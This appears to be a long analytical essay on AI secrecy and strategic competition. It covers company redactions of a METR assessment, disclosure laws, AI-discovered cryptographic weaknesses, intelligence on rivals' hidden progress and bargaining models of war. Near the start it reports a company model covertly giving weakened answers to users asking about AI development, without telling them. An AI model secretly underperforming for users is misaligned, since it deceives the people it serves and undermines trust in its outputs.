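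Just over a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. That gave it a commercial reason to release the model quickly, but it had also said in April that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class at scale, so the timing fits either explanation.

Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this restriction in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said it would make it visible.

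Anthropic's other restrictions on Fable 5 were already visible. A user who asked about cyberattacks or dangerous biology got a notice and an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic hid only the restriction on AI development, where the user was most likely to be a rival. It said this avoided accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that the company still let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

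If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, limiting rivals' use of it could be a safety measure. That justification would be more convincing if Anthropic had limited its own use too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use talk of safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

OpenAI has also used staged access. On 1 September 2026 it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. Staged access helps with both, because restricting a model for being too powerful shows governments that the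 company is cautious and advertises the model's power to investors.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but kept the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. In the version published in November 2026, METR stated its main conclusions freely. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow further acceleration and most of METR's strongest evidence.

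Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is both a safety reason and a competitive reason. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic should not help others speed it up. But a company with no interest in safety would also want to hide this information, particularly while preparing to sell shares.

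A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February risk report. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey on the use of Anthropic's models inside the company.

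Anthropic's August risk report shows how secrecy can affect what the public believes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic stated that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

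The difference between 1.97 and two is tiny, but Anthropic's safety policy set its threshold at a factor of two. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but readers would not have learned from it how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

British MPs then asked for the full assessment. In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. The same day, Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

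Byrne's second request separates the two motives better than his first. Public release would certainly have informed Anthropic's rivals, but confidential disclosure would inform them only if someone leaked it. Fear of leaks could still explain a refusal, but safety alone would be harder to cite as the reason, because a parliamentary committee is not racing to build AI.

Companies may also keep secrets to avoid embarrassment. In August 2026 dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both sent some information, but Rep. Greg Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had met the standard of transparency the members had demanded. Details of a lapse can help attackers, so a company can also cite safety as a reason for hiding its own mistakes.

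### What disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, is one of the few that deal directly with internal deployment. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so rivals do not see them.

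The law allows companies to redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A company can therefore lawfully give both safety and commercial reasons for the same redaction, though officials may have a record to examine later.

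The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 7.1, a developer's report on a model must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The developer sends the report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. By then it may have been using the model internally for months, and it may not have to report a model that it never sells.

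Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments. A company could comply with a general summary that told officials little about how fast its research was progressing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that many existing legal definitions of "deploy" might be broad enough to cover internal use, and that some explicitly include it, so regulators may already have more authority than they have used.

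Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report how their internal models score on tests of AI research, what share of the company's internal computing goes to those models, how long the models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would report benchmark results after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

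The information most useful to regulators could also be the most useful to rivals. If a company announced that it had moved most of its chips to internal research, competitors might feel forced to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish only summaries and give the details privately to regulators or auditors. This would address most of the competitive objections to disclosure, but it depends on officials being able to understand the details and keep them secret.

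### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

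The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing one program would not remove them. The remedy is to switch to newer algorithms, called post-quantum cryptography, that use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to switch several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

The government's own announcements on 2 December were confusing. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice that day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the government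 coordinating their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings. Partial disclosure can itself cause alarm, because people have to guess what is missing.

The safety reason for withholding the methods is strong, because anyone who had them could attack systems that will take years to replace. Anthropic had published its methods when the danger was smaller, as one would expect if its motive was safety. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

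The reasons for withholding the dates are harder to separate. Exact dates could help hostile governments work out how capable a model needs to be to find the weaknesses. They could also help competitors estimate how quickly the two companies' unreleased models are improving. Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the US government knew about the weaknesses before its warning, or whether its intelligence agencies used them in the meantime.

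The announcement itself revealed to every codebreaking agency in the world that there were weaknesses to find and that AI could find them. The companies evidently thought the warning justified revealing this. They noted that laboratories outside America also do this research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that others will too, and keeping a secret is less useful if rivals will soon discover it themselves.

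### When governments hide a capability and when they show it

Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine the same choice for military secrets in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), using American programmes from the Cold War. They study capabilities that work less well once an enemy knows about them. Revealing such a capability can deter the enemy or strengthen a state's position in negotiations, but it also lets the enemy prepare a defence.

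A state should generally hide a capability that the enemy could easily counter and that the state has no substitute for. It loses less by revealing one that the enemy cannot counter or that it could replace. A capability can deter only if the enemy knows something about it, so a state that hides one completely gains a wartime advantage but no influence in peacetime.

A state can sometimes reveal that a capability exists while hiding how it works. In August 1980 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could build aircraft that were very hard to detect by radar. The government did not acknowledge its first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, until 1988. The Soviet Union learned from the announcement that its air defences were vulnerable, but did not learn enough to fix them.

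Codebreaking is usually worth hiding, because a target that learns of it can change its codes. In 1927 British ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to the one-time pad, which nobody can break if its users follow the rules, and Britain lost a valuable source of intelligence. In the Second World War the British and Americans often sent a reconnaissance plane to find a convoy they already knew about from decrypted messages, so that the Germans would not suspect their codes had been broken.

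Governments have also asked companies to keep codebreaking methods secret. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful technique for attacking ciphers, now known as differential cryptanalysis. They learned that the NSA already knew about it, strengthened the standard against it and, at the agency's request, kept the technique secret. Academic cryptographers published it about 16 years later. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that publishing it would have weakened the American advantage in cryptography. Secrecy protected other ciphers from attackers who didn't know the technique, while allowing the NSA to continue breaking them.

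The December 2026 weaknesses put the American government in a similar position, since the NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. By Green and Long's reasoning, the government would have kept quiet if it expected the weaknesses to remain an American secret and valued foreign intelligence above all. Its warning makes more sense if it expected rivals to find them too, or feared for its own networks. It may also lose less intelligence by issuing the warning than it seems, because changing algorithms takes years and an agency that can break the old algorithm can still read messages it has already recorded.

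Cyber weapons have an even shorter life once revealed. Many depend on a flaw in a particular program, which its maker can often fix within weeks of learning about it. The NSA exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The thieves published the tool a month later, and in May North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix. By keeping the flaw secret, the NSA had preserved its weapon but left American and allied computers exposed to anyone who stole it.

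States can still use cyber weapons to deter rivals if they keep the details vague. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed malicious software inside Russia's electricity grid. Russia learned that its grid was at risk, but not which computers were infected. White House officials told the paper they had no security concerns about its report, which suggested that they wanted Russia to know.

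A government with a powerful AI system can choose more freely whether to reveal what the system can do than a government with a single cyber weapon can. If the system finds one flaw, it can probably find others, so the government can reveal the first as a demonstration. The proofs that companies published in 2026 similarly showed what their models could do without revealing how to build them. A government would have more reason to hide an AI system that had learned to track one type of submarine, because the submarines' owner could change how they moved if it found out.

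## How rivals judge each other's hidden progress

A state or company that hides its best AI still leaves some evidence of its progress, which its rivals have to interpret. They can usually see the chips and buildings that AI development needs, but rarely the ideas that determine how much developers can do with those chips.

### What outsiders can see

Data centres are the easiest things to find. Their chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the large chillers that remove it are hard to hide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity by comparing satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and satellites can also detect the power lines that supply it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent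 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Chips can also be traced through sales records, because very few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to show how much this evidence reveals. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

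Intelligence agencies can probably find more data centers than Epoch AI did, since it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. But satellites may miss sites that use less than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A million chips would fit into 100 sites of that size, though spreading one training run across them would slow it down.

The table shows what a rival can and cannot learn from the main kinds of evidence.

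| Evidence | What a rival can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much compute the buyer has | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| Data centres and power use | The size and growth of the largest sites | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Released models | The least that the developer can do | How much better its internal models are |
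| Hiring and publications | Which problems interest the developer | Whether it has solved them |

Rivals may not even know who uses a data centre, because AI companies rent computing power from cloud companies. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that a perfect analysis of a site might not show who uses it or how much they use.

A rival's sudden silence can also be evidence of hidden progress. Early in 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. Silence is less informative about AI companies, since most of the leading ones stopped describing their methods in detail years ago.

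### Why breakthroughs in algorithms are hardest to detect

Suppose a company with 100,000 chips discovers a training method that needs a third as much compute. It can now do work that would previously have taken 300,000 chips, but its buildings, power use and chip orders look the same. Perhaps only a few people know the method, and its code may be short enough to memorise.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it was released in January 2025. Better algorithms helped keep its cost low. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the shock over DeepSeek to the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and doubts that a great power would recognise the last step before superintelligence in time.

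However, DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and published a detailed account of the underlying model in December. The surprise in Washington came at least as much from inattention as from secrecy. A government that read the technical papers might therefore be surprised less often, though it would still miss methods that their inventors kept private.

A sudden jump to superintelligence may also be unlikely. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that AI has improved fairly steadily, and that China would probably notice an American transition that took months or years. American companies' security is probably too weak to keep Chinese spies out. But Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent. They might have accurate information about an American project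 and still fail to see its importance.

Spies could reveal progress by a rival that satellites can't detect. But the access that lets a spy measure that progress may also let the spy steal the method, and the victim can't easily tell which the spy intended. A state that expects spies can also feed them false information. AI Frontiers suggests that China might pretend to be further behind than it is, to avoid provoking sabotage.

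### How much a warning sign should change an estimate

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how an analyst should combine such clues. Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance that a rival has made a breakthrough at 5 per cent. A warning sign, such as the sudden transfer of many researchers to a secret project, appears 80 per cent of the time if there has been a breakthrough and 20 per cent of the time if there has not.

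In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a real breakthrough. The sign would appear in 40 of those 50 and in 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 cases with the sign would therefore involve a breakthrough, so an analyst who saw it would be looking at a breakthrough about 17 per cent of the time. The sign is four times as likely to appear when there is a breakthrough, but it is still probably a false alarm because breakthroughs are rare.

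A second, independent and equally reliable sign would appear in 32 of those 40 real cases and 38 of the 190 false ones, raising the estimate to 32 in 70, or about 46 per cent. A third such sign would raise it to 77 per cent.

These calculations go wrong if the signs share a source. If two intelligence agencies report the same rumour from the same engineer, the second report adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 17 per cent. An analyst who treated the reports as independent would raise it to 46 per cent, or to 93 per cent with four reports of the same rumour.

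Many sources are only partly independent. If there is an even chance that the second report repeats the first, and it is otherwise independent, two reports should raise the estimate to 24 per cent. The table shows how the results change with the analyst's starting belief.

| Starting belief | One sign | Two reports, half the time a repeat | Two independent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 6% | 14% |
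| 5% | 17% | 24% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 80% |

Two analysts with the same evidence could therefore reach very different conclusions. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is overblown might start with a 1 per cent chance that a rival is hiding an advance, and dismiss two good signs of one. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun might start at 20 per cent and be fairly sure after seeing the same signs. Both analysts would also need more than this evidence to decide how strong a suspicion would justify an attack.

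Selective reporting can also mislead ministers. An agency that watches ten independent signs of this kind should expect two to appear even if there has been no breakthrough. If it reports those two but not the eight that didn't appear, ministers may think the chance of a breakthrough is 46 per cent when it is close to zero.

Secrecy makes it harder for a rival without a breakthrough to reassure others that it has none. In the original example, the absence of the sign lowers the estimated chance of a breakthrough from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the rival hides its work so well that a real breakthrough would produce the sign only 30 per cent of the time, the sign's absence lowers the estimate only to 4 per cent.

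### The German bomb and the missile gap

Allied scientists had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. These facts showed that Germany was interested in fission, but not that it was building a bomb.

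In 1942 the German army decided that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which continued on a small scale. The same year, the United States began the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion.

In November 1944, Allied investigators found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of the year, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their first bomb in July and used two against Japan in August.

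The original fear was reasonable, since even a small chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb justified a great effort to prevent it. It is troubling that the Manhattan Project changed so little once its leaders learned that Germany was not close to building one. By then the project had other purposes and its own momentum, and an AI project that began in fear of a rival might continue in the same way.

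The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 began with real Soviet successes. The country tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In December, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype missiles ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought it could have 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962, but in 1961 it had four.

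The larger numbers were estimates of what Soviet industry could build, but many Americans took them as forecasts of what it would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. American satellites began returning photographs that August, and by September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the supposed gap was only one of the reasons.

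Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival's progress. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Clear photographs eventually settled the argument over missiles because analysts could count the launchers in them. An algorithm can't be photographed in the same way, so a mistaken belief about a rival's AI could last longer.

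### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 a rumour about a rival's unpublished work led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars in less than a week. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using several companies' AI models in a private collaboration. In August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This was a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluids with viscosity and carries a $1 million prize.

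According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had heard rumours of a breakthrough by Anthropic's models and was curious whether OpenAI's could do it too. OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems. A group of about 10,000 agents solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began.

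OpenAI contacted the pair the next day to offer a joint announcement and found that they had solved only the Euler problem. The rumour had been wrong about the problem and about Anthropic, which had no official part in the work. Still, the rumour had prompted OpenAI to produce a greater result than the one it was trying to match. Buckmaster said that outside pressure also led him and Alpöge to publish before their write-ups were ready.

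Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method, according to Scientific American. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts that the pair had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication. It said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but at first it could not rule this out. It has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science.

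The similar methods are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, because a shared source can explain them. Both the pair's Euler proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof use an outside force, an approach that few mathematicians were pursuing. But Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the strategy. OpenAI also says it gave versions of the problem with and without a force to separate groups of agents.

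Buckmaster alleged that in the private talks that followed, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted to remove Alpöge from the authorship because he worked for Anthropic. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denied trying to deprive Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark. TNW had not verified either account.

The people involved could phone each other, and computers can check the final result in their field. Even so, outsiders still have to decide whom to believe, because OpenAI holds the training records that might settle the question of the drafts. Rival governments would usually have less evidence and less reason to trust each other's explanations.

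### Would a faster, more open race be safer?

In a RAND collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long, uncertain period before the arrival of AGI, which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. Until it arrives, states can't tell how close their rivals are to building it or what those rivals intend, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

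If uncertainty is the danger, Kreps argues, reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for mistakes. She also expects AGI itself to help, because it could simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals who used similar simulations might misread each other less often. Her argument requires governments and leading companies to be open enough that they can follow one another's progress through published tests, the size of training runs and other signs. She accepts that this is hard, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

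Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed itself is dangerous. The editors set his chapter against Kreps's argument, though he does not answer Kreps by name. He points out that companies sometimes used to keep a finished model for many months before releasing it, while outside testing now often lasts only days or weeks. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

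Brundage also thinks fast progress would make it harder for governments to judge one another. Cold War leaders had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up hotlines, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks. He shares Karl Mueller's concern that fear of a rival's breakthrough could be enough to prompt an attack.

A shorter period of danger is safer only if the yearly risk doesn't rise too much. Ten years with a 1 per cent chance of war each year carry a total risk of about 10 per cent, while five years at 3 per cent carry about 14 per cent. Kreps gives no reason to expect the yearly risk to stay low while progress speeds up, and Brundage gives several reasons to expect it to rise.

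Kreps's argument for openness is stronger than her argument for speed, and a government could accept one without the other. She assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since they wrote has been closer to Brundage's forecast, so the uncertain period that acceleration could remove is shorter. Faster progress has not brought more openness either, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

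### The "dead zone" for inspection

Rivals could avoid much of this guesswork by letting inspectors in. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, explain why inspecting AI is unusually difficult. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply they are built into the economy and the armed forces.

| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
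|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles | Warships and aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology | Cyber weapons and AI |

Nuclear technology is hard to judge from outside because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States have still accepted intrusive inspections because a visitor to a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. Warships have many uses, but observers can recognise them without going aboard.

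AI falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control, where violations are hard to detect without inspections that reveal too much. The same model might plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an invasion, and to tell which, an inspector would need extensive access to its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. That access could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses, so a state might refuse inspection even if it was keeping its promises. Its rival could not tell that refusal from an attempt to hide a violation.

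Whether rivals can escape the dead zone depends partly on what inspectors need to know. Checking that nobody is using a model for war may require more access than rivals would tolerate, but checking how many chips a site has, or whether they are switched off, reveals much less. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could reliably monitor chips at declared sites and, as a last resort, shut the sites down. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not the commercial and political objections that Vaynman and Volpe consider decisive. Any verification agreement would need a way to confirm compliance without revealing unrelated secrets, and Brundage hopes better auditing methods could provide one.

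Vaynman and Volpe also assume that rivals will see most breakthroughs anyway, because companies lead AI development and have strong commercial reasons to publicise their successes. The Navier–Stokes proof fits that assumption, since OpenAI announced it three days after its agents found it. In the announcement, OpenAI also revealed that it had been training a model significantly more capable than its best public one, but outsiders learned little about what else that model could do.

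## Why a coming shift in power can make war look rational

Rivals may fight because they misjudge each other's AI. The bargaining model of war explains why two governments might also fight when they understand each other perfectly, if both know that one of them will soon be much stronger.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that can guess how it would end should both gain by agreeing to a similar result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them. He argued that many explanations of war show only that a state expected to gain more than it lost by fighting, not why it couldn't gain still more from a deal.

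In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30. These divisions make up the bargaining range, which is wider when war costs more.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is private information, which one side has and the other lacks. If both players were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no split of the $100 would satisfy both. They can't easily correct such mistakes by talking, because each gains from looking stronger than it is.

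Japan had this difficulty in 1903, when it was negotiating with Russia over Korea and Manchuria. Russia refused to compromise, largely because its leaders believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan knew that its army was better than the Russians thought, and it knew Russia's weaknesses well from its spies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. The two countries went to war in 1904.

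The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but once it was stronger it would have gained by pushing harder there, and nobody could have made it keep the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

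In a commitment problem, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. This can happen even if the declining state doesn't expect an attack and no one has hidden or unusually aggressive aims.

Promises about AI are also hard to trust because a state's motives may change. Fearon's model assumes they never do, but Patell and Guest point out that new leaders may take office, and that existing leaders may want more once dominance is within reach. A rival could therefore believe that an American president sincerely intended to share the benefits of AI and still doubt that the United States would do so.

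### Why the speed of the shift matters

A rising state can try to keep the peace by offering its declining rival everything it has today and a generous share of the future. That promise about the future is believable only up to a point, because the rising state will never accept less later than it could then get by fighting. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this limit makes war unavoidable when power shifts so far and so fast that the declining state can win more by fighting now than the rising state can believably offer.

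Powell found the same mechanism behind wars that seem to have other causes. If attacking first brings a large advantage, a state that holds back gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Suppose that in Fearon's example whoever strikes first has a 75% chance of winning. Each player then expects $55 from striking first, and no division of $100 gives both players that much. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare, and that a first-strike advantage usually just reduces the range of deals both sides would accept.

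Two states cannot both have a decisive strategic advantage, but Powell argues that an indivisible prize does not in itself explain war. The two sides could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser would have no reason to honour the draw, so this is again a commitment problem.

His account also explains why better information sometimes leads to war. Britain understood Hitler's aims better in August 1939 than it had a year earlier, and this made it more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Likewise, openness about AI would confirm a government's fears if its rival was about to pull ahead, though it could calm a government whose fears were groundless.

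### A simple test of when war pays

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 a year. If the declining state fights this year, it wins with probability p, and the winner keeps the whole prize for good. Next year its chance of winning falls to p − Δ. It values a payoff next year at d times the same payoff this year, so a prize of 1 in every future year is worth W = d/(1 − d) today. War reduces its payoff by c, where 1 is the value of one year's prize.

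Fighting now is worth:

p(1 + W) − c

If the declining state waits, its rival can give it at most all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. From next year the rival will offer only enough to prevent a war. A war next year would be worth W(p − Δ) − dc in today's terms. If that is negative, the declining state has no believable threat and the rival can take everything. War therefore pays if:

p(1 + W) − c > 1 + max(0, W(p − Δ) − dc)

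Suppose p is 0.5, Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.9, so that W is 9. The declining state has an even chance of winning now but only a one-in-ten chance next year. War now is worth 5 − c, and waiting is worth 1 if c is at least 1. At c = 3, war is worth 2, so it is better than waiting. At c = 4, both are worth 1, and when c is higher, waiting is better.

A slower shift lets the rival prevent war by giving up part of the prize each year. Suppose that c is 1 and the same fall of 0.4 takes eight years, at 0.05 a year. War now is still worth 4 to the declining state. But that state will be nearly as strong next year, so it can count on 3.15 from the years after this one. The rival can make up the difference with 0.85 of this year's prize, and can repeat the bargain every year. With c at 1, the declining state gains nothing by going to war if the shift takes six years or more in equal steps.

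The test also assumes that after the shift, the rival bargains hard enough to keep everything the two sides gain by avoiding war. If the declining state could secure that whole gain, and war would bring both sides equal losses, fighting now would be worthwhile only if those losses were below about 1.6. Fearon notes that a declining state would not need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. But its rival would have no reason to believe such a threat.

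### How much suspicion is enough

A government worried about a secret AI project would not know whether a shift in power was coming. Suppose a shift is coming with probability q, and otherwise p stays at 0.5. If no shift is coming, war is a mistake, because the government could have taken this year's whole prize and kept a strong position afterwards.

| Cost of war, c | Value of war now | Value of waiting if the shift is real | Value of waiting if it is not | War pays if q exceeds |
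|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.6 | 17% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.7 | 26% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 44% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | Never |

At c = 1, attacking gains 3 if the shift is real and loses only 0.6 if it isn't, so a fairly weak suspicion is enough to favour war. If one warning sign led an analyst to put the probability of a real shift at 17 per cent, that would be just enough at c = 1, and a second sign that raised it to 46 per cent would be just enough at c = 3.

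These thresholds depend on the rival giving up all of this year's prize. A rival with no secret breakthrough might see no reason to give up so much, and a rival with one might not want to reveal it by doing so. If the rival offered only half the prize, the thresholds at costs of 1, 2 and 3 would fall to about 3, 7 and 17 per cent.

But an American breakthrough would threaten another state's survival only if several things were true. Patell and Guest list three that the state might doubt: that AI can give a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to crush that state. If the state's government gave each an even chance, assuming the ones before it were true, q would be 12.5 per cent. At that level of suspicion, war would not pay even if it cost nothing, as long as the government's rival made the full concession. The government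 might also expect the advantage to be temporary, which would make waiting even more attractive.

### Why nuclear weapons can remove the incentive

In this example, waiting is worth at least 1 even if the shift is certain. A war that costs more than p(1 + W) − 1 is therefore worse than waiting, whatever the value of q. That limit is 4 when the attacker has an even chance of winning, and only 9 when it is certain to win.

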